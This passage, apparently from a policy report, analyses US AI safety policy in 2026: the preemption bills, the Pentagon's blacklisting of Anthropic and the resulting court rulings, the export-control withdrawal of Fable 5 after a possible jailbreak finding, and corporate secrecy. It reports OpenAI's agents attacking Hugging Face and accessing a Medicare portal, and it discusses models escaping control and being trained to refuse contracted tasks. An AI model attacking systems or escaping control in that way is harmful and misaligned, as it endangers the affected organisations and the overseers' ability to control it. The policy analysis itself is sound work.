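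Cimino promised to revise the preemption clauses so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Wiblin objected that states still would not be able to order a shutdown. On 5 November the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December.

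Anthropic's influence may extend to other bills. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing one that autumn, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to unnamed sources quoted by Punchbowl and relayed by Newsquawk. It is unclear whether the company wanted that bill to be stricter or weaker.

### The White House accord

The six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 agreed to less than any of these bills requires. The accord covers internal controls, outside audits and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported, and Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". No court can enforce it, and a later president could abandon it.

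Voluntary promises can lead to law. Developers were already publishing safety frameworks when California's SB 53 made them compulsory, which probably made the bill easier to pass. The accord could likewise make it easier to pass a law requiring outside audits. It could equally help opponents of legislation, who can now claim that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

### Do safety rules protect large companies?

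Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Critics of AI companies usually use the term to mean that companies weaken safety rules. Other critics, including many investors and developers of open models, suspect large companies of supporting safety rules to burden smaller competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of doing this by spreading fear.

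The second charge has a sound economic basis. An audit may cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company. If it costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.05% of its revenue, while one with revenue of $50 million pays 10%. Rules can also hurt open models, which anyone may download and run. Developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so requiring them to be able to shut down every copy would effectively ban open release, and companies that sell access to closed models would gain. Critics of SB 1047 raised this problem, and its sponsor limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controls.

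The main bills exempt most small companies. SB 53 covers only developers of very large models, and it reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic cited the exemption for smaller companies as a reason to support the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. They would have had less reason to oppose it if they had expected it to protect them from competitors.

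A company can still gain from a rule that covers only its large competitors. Anthropic already published much of what SB 53 requires, so complying cost it little. It argued that without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That is a reason for a common rule, but a company that wanted its competitors to spend more would say the same thing, so support for a rule that costs a company little is weak evidence of its motives.

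The changes to the bills are better evidence, and they mostly support the first charge. Companies and their allies got weaker enforcement in SB 1047 and RAISE, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement. Anthropic's draft would have made it hard for anyone to halt its models or those of OpenAI, Google and Meta, so it was probably not designed to burden competitors.

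## What does military interest do to AI safety policy?

The Trump administration's two clashes with Anthropic in 2026 had almost opposite causes. In February, the administration banned the company from military work after it refused to lift two limits on how the armed forces could use its AI. In June, officials made Anthropic withdraw two new models because they thought people could misuse them.

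As a customer, a government can reward companies that drop their limits and punish those that keep them. It can also control who gets access to a model that might help an enemy. Because it competes with other states, it has a reason to reject rules that would slow its own companies.

### From Project Maven to the end of Google's pledge

In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest probably led to both decisions, because Google had shown little sign of wanting to end the work. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the protest affected Google much more than it affected the armed forces.

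Staff protests at other companies failed. In 2018, Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and it refused. Amazon suspended those sales in 2020, but only after the murder of George Floyd set off nationwide protests. In 2019, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft also refused, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would not withhold technology from democratically elected institutions. Pentagon officials made the same argument more bluntly in 2026.

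Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* notes that Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Google's executives said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Staff had won the ban less than seven years earlier, but it was a company policy that Google could change without asking them.

### Anthropic's two limits

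Anthropic accepted military work within limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

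These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

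Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He based this on Anthropic's training and testing, and the company's researchers were well placed to judge Claude's reliability. His case against mass surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it rested mainly on the view that existing laws were written before lawmakers anticipated what AI makes possible, and AI researchers have no more authority on that question than other citizens.

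When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

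Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any commercial business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The ban on contractors was potentially the most damaging part, because Anthropic could survive without military revenue, but many of its private customers and suppliers also worked for the Pentagon.

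### The staff letter and OpenAI's agreement

By the day before the deadline, more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and asked their employers to refuse the same demands. As with Szilard's 1939 pact, a joint refusal would work only if everyone kept to it.

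OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so the letter did not produce a common refusal. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that their agreement included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked, but he was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff may have helped to obtain whatever safeguards the agreement contained, but no public evidence shows that they did.

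The signatories were about 0.08% of the workforce of Google's parent company and at least 0.4% of OpenAI's. They had only a few days to organise, and some signed anonymously. Even so, a chief executive could ignore 160 signatures more easily than the 4,000 against Project Maven.

Some of the employees carried on after the agreement. In March, OpenAI and Google staff acting in their personal capacities filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic competes with their employers, so their support suggests that they cared more about the limits than about who won the contract.

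Leung predicted a split between firms that refuse military work and firms that accept it. This had partly happened, although Anthropic wanted to keep most of the work. Accepting military work can bring legal help as well as revenue. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that when plaintiffs in Mississippi sued xAI, Justice Department lawyers intervened to argue that the company was vital to national security. The lawyers said xAI's Grok model supported classified operations and had played a part in strikes on Iran.

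### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Decision in 2026 | For Anthropic, by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August | For the Pentagon, by two appeals judges to one on 25 September |
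| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude might not do what it needed |
| Effect | The designation and the wider bans fell | The second designation stayed in force |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech, denied it a hearing and gone beyond what Section 3252 allows. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

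Officials' behaviour also made their fears hard to believe. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued, because it did not want to manage military purchasing during an active conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude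 to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

That fear makes more sense for future models than for those already installed, because Anthropic could train a new model to refuse some military tasks. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each model before approving it, so they would probably notice if Claude refused a common request, but they might miss a refusal that occurred only in rare circumstances. The same is true of any company's model, so this alone can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

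The majority's reading of the law could affect companies that have no dispute with the administration. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that this reading may turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into one that officials can use against American companies whose restrictions hinder the military. A company's researchers might find that a model makes too many mistakes on a task and train it to refuse that task. Under this reading, the refusal could count as a supply-chain risk, which would give the researchers' managers a reason to leave it out or not to look for the problem.

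Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they can use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies can buy it.

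### Who should decide what the armed forces may do?

A better argument for the Pentagon's position than the one in Michael's memo is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but cannot remove the head of a company. Congress can also prohibit a weapon or form of surveillance that is legal but should not be. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the technology will do.

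Anthropic replied that it had set its terms in advance and had never objected to a particular operation. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. If so, Thayer's worry was justified for those exceptions. But the Pentagon could have solved the problem by switching to another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. It did not have to stop its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

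In June 2026 both chambers of Congress had drafts of the annual defence bill that would make it harder to designate a company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's refusal very likely prompted this provision. The Senate's draft also required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use lethal force, and came close to banning AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The refusal had less to do with the rule on lethal force, since the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons has used almost the same words since 2012.

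Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Yet on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, unlike a nuclear physicist without clearance. Its commercial value helped it keep a safety limit that the armed forces wanted it to drop. Lin's ruling against the wider boycott also helped, and a smaller company might have given in before any court could act.

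### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

After the White House began delaying new model releases in June 2026, some of the president's allies accused it of forgetting about China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that America was in a global race, that the way to win was to favour innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later made the same argument against a pause.

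As an objection to a safety rule, the argument needs four premises:

1. The rule would slow American companies appreciably.
2. Chinese developers would carry on, and are close enough to take the lead.
3. The country in the lead would gain a large and lasting advantage.
4. Losing that advantage would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent.

Whether a safety rule slows AI development depends on the rule. Companies can publish safety plans and report incidents without training their models any more slowly. Even a delayed release need not delay research, because a company can keep using the model internally to develop the next one. But the company does lose revenue that helps pay for chips. One venture capitalist told Axios that the White House's intervention was "hugely bearish" for investors.

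The evidence for the second premise is better. Axios reported that Chinese AI systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity in two security evaluations. If the gap is that small, even a short American pause could matter. But Chinese developers caught up on cybersecurity while American companies were going as fast as they could, so speed alone does not seem to protect a lead.

The third premise is harder to test, because nobody knows how long an advantage in AI would last. If the advantage is worth protecting, a government can also do so by slowing the other side. The AI Policy Network, for example, led a coalition supporting a bill to bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment closer to America's. Safety advocates can support such controls without wanting American companies to go faster.

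The government has not always put the race first either. Transformer reported that in June the government decided not to add DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to its trade blacklist, apparently to avoid increasing tension with Beijing. An administration that will give up some of its lead for diplomacy could also do so for safety.

Safety researchers disagree most with people like Sacks about the fourth premise. An American lead is useful if the danger is that a Chinese model will help the Chinese armed forces, but being first gives Americans no protection if the danger is that a powerful model escapes human control, and racing could make that accident more likely. Someone who thinks such an accident is very unlikely can reasonably accept the premise, so the dispute about China is partly about how dangerous AI is. Oppenheimer's committee faced a similar objection over the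 hydrogen bomb.

Both sides could escape the problem if China slowed down too. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the two sides planned another exchange by November. An incident channel does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, and a real limit would need a way to check that the other country was complying. But the talks weaken the claim that China would never discuss the risks.

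### How the government withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June 2026 and did not tell the company to hold it back.

Soon afterwards, researchers at Amazon got Fable to reveal flaws in some software code. They may have found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, but outsiders could not tell whether they had. Amazon reported the findings to Anthropic, and an independent security expert thought they were minor. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described them to administration officials in a call already scheduled for other reasons.

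The White House asked Amazon to speak to Bessent and reportedly brought in the National Security Agency. Officials then called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and the related Mythos 5 for all users, according to Transformer's account of the press reports. Anthropic replied that the findings were not a serious concern, but Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not change their minds. Trump allowed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to put export controls on the models.

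Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, but here they amounted to a complete ban because Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. Amodei reportedly told Lutnick that the company could not offer the model on those terms, and Lutnick answered that this was the point.

Researchers therefore had a part in the decision, since the government would probably not have acted that month without Amazon's finding. But the finding reached the White House through a chief executive whose company both competes with Anthropic in AI and has invested heavily in it. Mostly political appointees judged how serious the finding was. They may also have had other motives, because the White House was already annoyed that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos without telling the administration.

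Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's chief security officer, led a group of cybersecurity experts who urged the administration to restore Fable. They argued that the restrictions hurt people defending computer systems more than they hurt attackers. The two sides disagreed about whether withdrawing a model that can find software flaws makes software more or less secure. The answer depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws before attackers find them by other means.

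Technical staff had more influence once the ban was in place. Anthropic sent senior employees to Washington, where they met Lutnick's department, Cairncross and the head of CAISI. The company and the White House began writing common tests for future jailbreaks, to measure how far someone had got past the safeguards, what abilities this exposed, and what harm could follow. Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress", and the government let Mythos return on a limited basis before Fable.

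### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The White House next asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model in stages and made it widely available after negotiating with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

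OpenAI could formally have refused, but the government had just used export controls to take a competitor's models off the market, so the request carried an obvious threat. There was no published rule for how dangerous a model had to be before officials would object, or for what would satisfy them. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

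An order by President Joe Biden had required companies to share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether users could get around a model's safeguards. Trump scrapped that requirement when he took office, though it would have given the government some of the information it now needed. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed way to rate jailbreaks might have made the export controls unnecessary. In June Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models by 1 August.

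Few officials have the expertise to run such a system. CAISI had a budget of $15 million in 2026, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's own AI plans. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute noted that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. Officials who can't test a model properly have to rely on the company that made it or on a competitor, as they did with Fable. That gives corporate researchers considerable influence over technical standards. One startup founder warned that companies might learn to game the standards.

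### When security officials want what researchers want

The withdrawal of Fable was among the strongest actions any government had taken on the release of an AI model. California's legislators spent two years and had one bill vetoed before they got a law requiring developers to publish their safety plans. The Trump administration had promised to deregulate AI, but it was able to take two models away from their users almost at once because it regarded them as a matter of national security. Safety researchers outside a company had rarely managed to delay its commercial releases.

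But officials used that power to control who could use the models, and their February dispute with Anthropic was also about control. The officials wanted to keep dangerous abilities away from foreigners and criminals, and to stop private companies from restricting the armed forces. Safety researchers can expect military support when they warn that foreigners or criminals could gain those abilities, but opposition when they warn that their own government might use AI recklessly, however good their evidence that the model is unreliable.

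Security officials have good reason to fear a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks American computer systems. But they may also want such a model's abilities for themselves, and worry that China will build it if American companies don't. Export controls would do little to prevent an escape, because a company could keep the model from every customer and still lose control of it in its own data centre.

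## What does secrecy keep from policymakers?

When the White House withdrew Fable 5, outsiders could not tell how serious the reported flaw was. Secrecy often causes this problem. Researchers outside a company may know too little to give useful advice, and those who work there may not be free to share what they know.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Trade secrecy means a company withholds information because rivals could profit from it. Security secrecy covers details that would help someone cause harm or steal a model, such as an unfixed software flaw. Governments impose classification by law, as the United States did on nuclear research.

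| Kind | Who imposes it | Purpose | Who may still see the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | A company | To keep an advantage over competitors | Staff, and partners who sign confidentiality agreements |
| Security secrecy | A company or individual researchers | To prevent misuse or theft | People they trust to use it safely, such as the makers of the flawed software |
| Classification | A government | To protect national security | People with clearance and a need to know |

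The same document can be secret for several reasons. A description of how a company trained a model to find software flaws might help both competitors and criminals, so the company can cite security for withholding something it would have hidden from competitors anyway. One test of its motives is whether it will show the document in confidence to officials, who aren't its competitors. But even a sincere company may refuse if it expects officials to leak the document.

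Companies also withhold information because they fear lawsuits. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), copyright cases discourage developers from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing the results of risk tests could likewise help injured customers sue.

### How much do companies disclose?

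The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years. It covers foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and adapt to many uses. For the third and newest edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no criteria. Thirty-four criteria concern what goes into a company's flagship model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release.

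Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

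The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but comparing the two scores exaggerates the decline. Only nine criteria stayed the same and 55 were new, which is why Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) urges caution about the comparison. Four companies were also new to the index and scored badly, while the other nine averaged 49.

Companies' actions are better evidence of a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. AI21 Labs stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it used. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

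IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. But IBM said its model cost about $10 million, so competitors had less to learn from it than from a frontier model. Wan and colleagues found that developers said least about computing power for the models thought to use the most. Commercial value would explain that pattern. However, the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for this information before they buy, so customers can also push a company towards openness.

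A regulator trying to prevent severe harm would need at least five kinds of information. The table shows how much of it the 13 companies made public in 2025.

| What a regulator would need | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Abilities of unreleased models | Nine published a roadmap of planned models or features. Twelve published tests of a model's abilities, but only at release. |
| Internal deployment | Seven described the stages of a release, which may begin inside the company. No criterion covers what unreleased models do there. |
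| Incidents | Companies met 43% of the criteria on monitoring after release, which include incident reporting. Four companies met none. |
| Training methods | Companies met 31% of the criteria on acquiring data and 26% of those on computing power. About half described their training stages. |
| Test results | Four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked. One let outsiders reproduce its risk tests. |

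Disclosure may have improved since. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models from August.

The top two rows matter most for prevention, because a company may use a model on its own research for months before publishing anything about it. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who was leaving OpenAI, wrote that there was no large gap between what AI companies had internally and what the public could use. Outsiders can't easily check whether that is still true. Most of them learned from news reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

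Policymakers also lack information about models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

### From GPT-2 to publication review

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive material on a large scale. OpenAI published a paper and a small version immediately, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had released a similar model, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the risks, but it could protect the public only while nobody else could afford to repeat the work.

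OpenAI's later restrictions have lasted longer. In 2020 it described GPT-3's size and training data in a paper, but let outsiders use the model only through its servers. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, computing power and training method. OpenAI gave both a commercial and a security reason for this, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

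OpenAI also published a long "system card" on GPT-4's dangers and what outside testers had found. Brundage's teams had started the company's outside testing programme and led work on its first few system cards. OpenAI therefore became more open about risks as it became more secretive about methods. Its 2025 scores fit this pattern, since it met 60% of the criteria on risks and none of those on computing power.

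Google has become more guarded too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Google also published its documents on Gemini 2.5 late, and British legislators questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until the company disbanded it. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he said the limits had "become too much" for him. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, quotes the company's reply, which praised his plans for independent research but did not address the complaint.

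Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays a WIRED investigation. Four unnamed people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

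OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the economic team's work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI was putting AI into the world and so had to take responsibility for the outcomes.

The complaint and the denial could both be accurate, because a team can publish more papers while its managers hold back the least flattering ones. Outsiders would need to see any papers that were held back to know whether this happened. Cunningham's complaint was about economic research, and OpenAI discloses more about the risks of its models than most companies in the index.

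A researcher who resigns gains the freedom to publish but loses access to inside information. Brundage expected to lose some information about the most advanced models, but he thought public evidence was still enough to persuade policymakers to act quickly. He also thought they would be less likely to dismiss his warnings as hype once he had left the industry. Cunningham now works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

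### Two incidents in 2026

Officials may hear about an incident late because the developer did not notice it, or noticed but waited to report it. The two problems need different solutions.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report on the incident. The *Guardian* had reported OpenAI's admission by 22 July, in an article linked by *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company.

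The other incident involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access reportedly took place on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September. Without an exact date in August, we can only give ranges for how long OpenAI took to learn of the access and then to tell the government.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
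|---|---|---|
| Incident began | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its role | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI disclosed it | By 22 July, to the public | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| Delay before detection | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| Delay before disclosure | Up to 2 days | 10 to 40 days |
| Total | Up to 11 days | 84 days |

Most of the delay in the Hugging Face case came from a failure to detect the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, announced it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so regulators would have heard sooner from Hugging Face than from OpenAI. OpenAI and two outside groups did not publish detailed accounts until 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents as the source.

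In the Medicare case, more than half of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew about the access, even if it found out as early as 1 August. OpenAI then took the remaining days to disclose it. If OpenAI learned of the access before 26 August, it took longer than the 15 days that California allows for reporting a critical safety incident. That law may not cover this incident, however, and does not require reports to Australia. A company may need some of this time to work out what happened, but an early, incomplete report would have let Australian officials start checking their own systems.

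A legal deadline can shorten the delay in disclosure, but it doesn't speed up detection. It may even discourage a company from looking, because the time limit starts only when the company finds something. To speed up detection, a regulator would have to require monitoring, such as complete logs of what agents do outside the company's network, and make sure that someone reads the logs.

### Can the US government classify AI research?

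The US government has several powers over research, but none lets it classify AI research in general. The president's ordinary classification system covers information the government owns, produces or controls. Officials could use it to classify a model a contractor builds for the Pentagon, but not a paper a professor or company writes independently.

The Invention Secrecy Act applies to private inventors, as cryptographers discovered in 1978, but only when they seek a patent. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues expected it to have little effect on AI because researchers put their results online almost immediately. They also doubted that many researchers would voluntarily let the government screen their papers. Companies that now review their own papers might object less to government screening.

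Officials withdrew Fable 5 using export controls, which generally do not cover published research. Congress could go further and make AI research "born secret", like nuclear Restricted Data. Fischer and colleagues thought this very unlikely unless security concerns rose substantially, and noted that many legal experts would think it unconstitutional.

The First Amendment is the main obstacle to an AI classification scheme. Courts presume that prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance, are unconstitutional, and Mark and Scher think such a scheme would be a classic prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be easier to show for instructions that someone could use to build a weapon tomorrow than for a training method that might contribute to a dangerous model in three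 years.

Courts have not settled whether even nuclear secrecy always meets this standard. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

Mark and Scher expect courts to give academic research more protection than commercial research. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns during training. If so, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop a professor from explaining how to build one. Mark and Scher still consider classification a sound way to restrict dangerous AI if Congress writes the law carefully.

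Classification would affect researchers unequally. Those with clearance might learn more than they do now, if companies had to share restricted work with them. But they could not use what they learned in a public warning, and colleagues without clearance could not check their conclusions.

### What secrecy protects

Some information is much more useful to attackers than to policymakers. In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Publishing the details before Firefox's developers had fixed the flaws would have put its users at risk. OpenAI lets only approved security customers use the model. A legislator deciding whether to regulate such models needs to know how many flaws they can find and how serious those flaws are, but not how to exploit them.

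Secrecy also protects models from theft. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it outside the developer's control, which would endanger the public as well as the company's profits. Wan and colleagues nevertheless think companies can describe their precautions in general terms with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies did so, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

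Secrecy about training methods is harder to judge. It may slow a reckless competitor, but it also prevents outside safety researchers from studying faults that arise in training. Models of AI races are not much help, since knowing more about competitors makes companies more careful in some models and less careful in others.

### Telling regulators alone

A company could give officials many of the details that it cannot safely publish. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU's AI Act also relies mainly on information that developers give to regulators. Wan and colleagues find that the Act requires little public disclosure, although developers must publish a summary of their training data.

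Companies could give regulators alone the detailed tests of unreleased models, the permissions those models have inside the company, logs from incidents, and the prompts that led a model to give dangerous answers. The public could still learn that a model had crossed a risk threshold, when an incident happened and how well the safeguards worked, since none of this would help a competitor much. Companies have less reason to send regulators every detail of a training method, but regulators may need parts of it to understand why a model behaved dangerously.

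Outside researchers could not challenge an agency's conclusions without seeing the evidence, and an agency with few technical staff might miss a problem that those researchers would have noticed. Officials may also have their own reasons to keep quiet, as the Atomic Energy Commission did about reactor safety. According to Brundage, nobody has yet worked out how a company can prove that it is safe without revealing information that is valuable or open to misuse. He notes that the same difficulty has been a major barrier to arms control agreements.

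Publishing later would reduce some of these harms. Once most users have installed the fix for a software flaw, an attacker gains little from reading about it, so a regulator could release the full incident report then. Trade secrets may stay valuable for longer, but companies replace their best models every few months, so many of these secrets probably won't be worth much after two or three years.

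## Can outside evaluators and protected disclosure make up for secrecy?

Outsiders have two lawful ways to learn what an AI company keeps secret. An outside organisation, called an external evaluator, can examine the company's models or safety practices under contract and publish its findings. An employee can also make a protected disclosure, a report of danger or wrongdoing for which the law forbids retaliation. An evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show, whereas an employee may know about problems that the company would rather keep from evaluators. But the employee takes a much bigger personal risk by reporting them.

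### Evaluation on the company's terms

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, did some of the earliest outside evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude. It later asked people not to call this work an audit. The work was an informal pilot done under non-disclosure agreements, and METR did not claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

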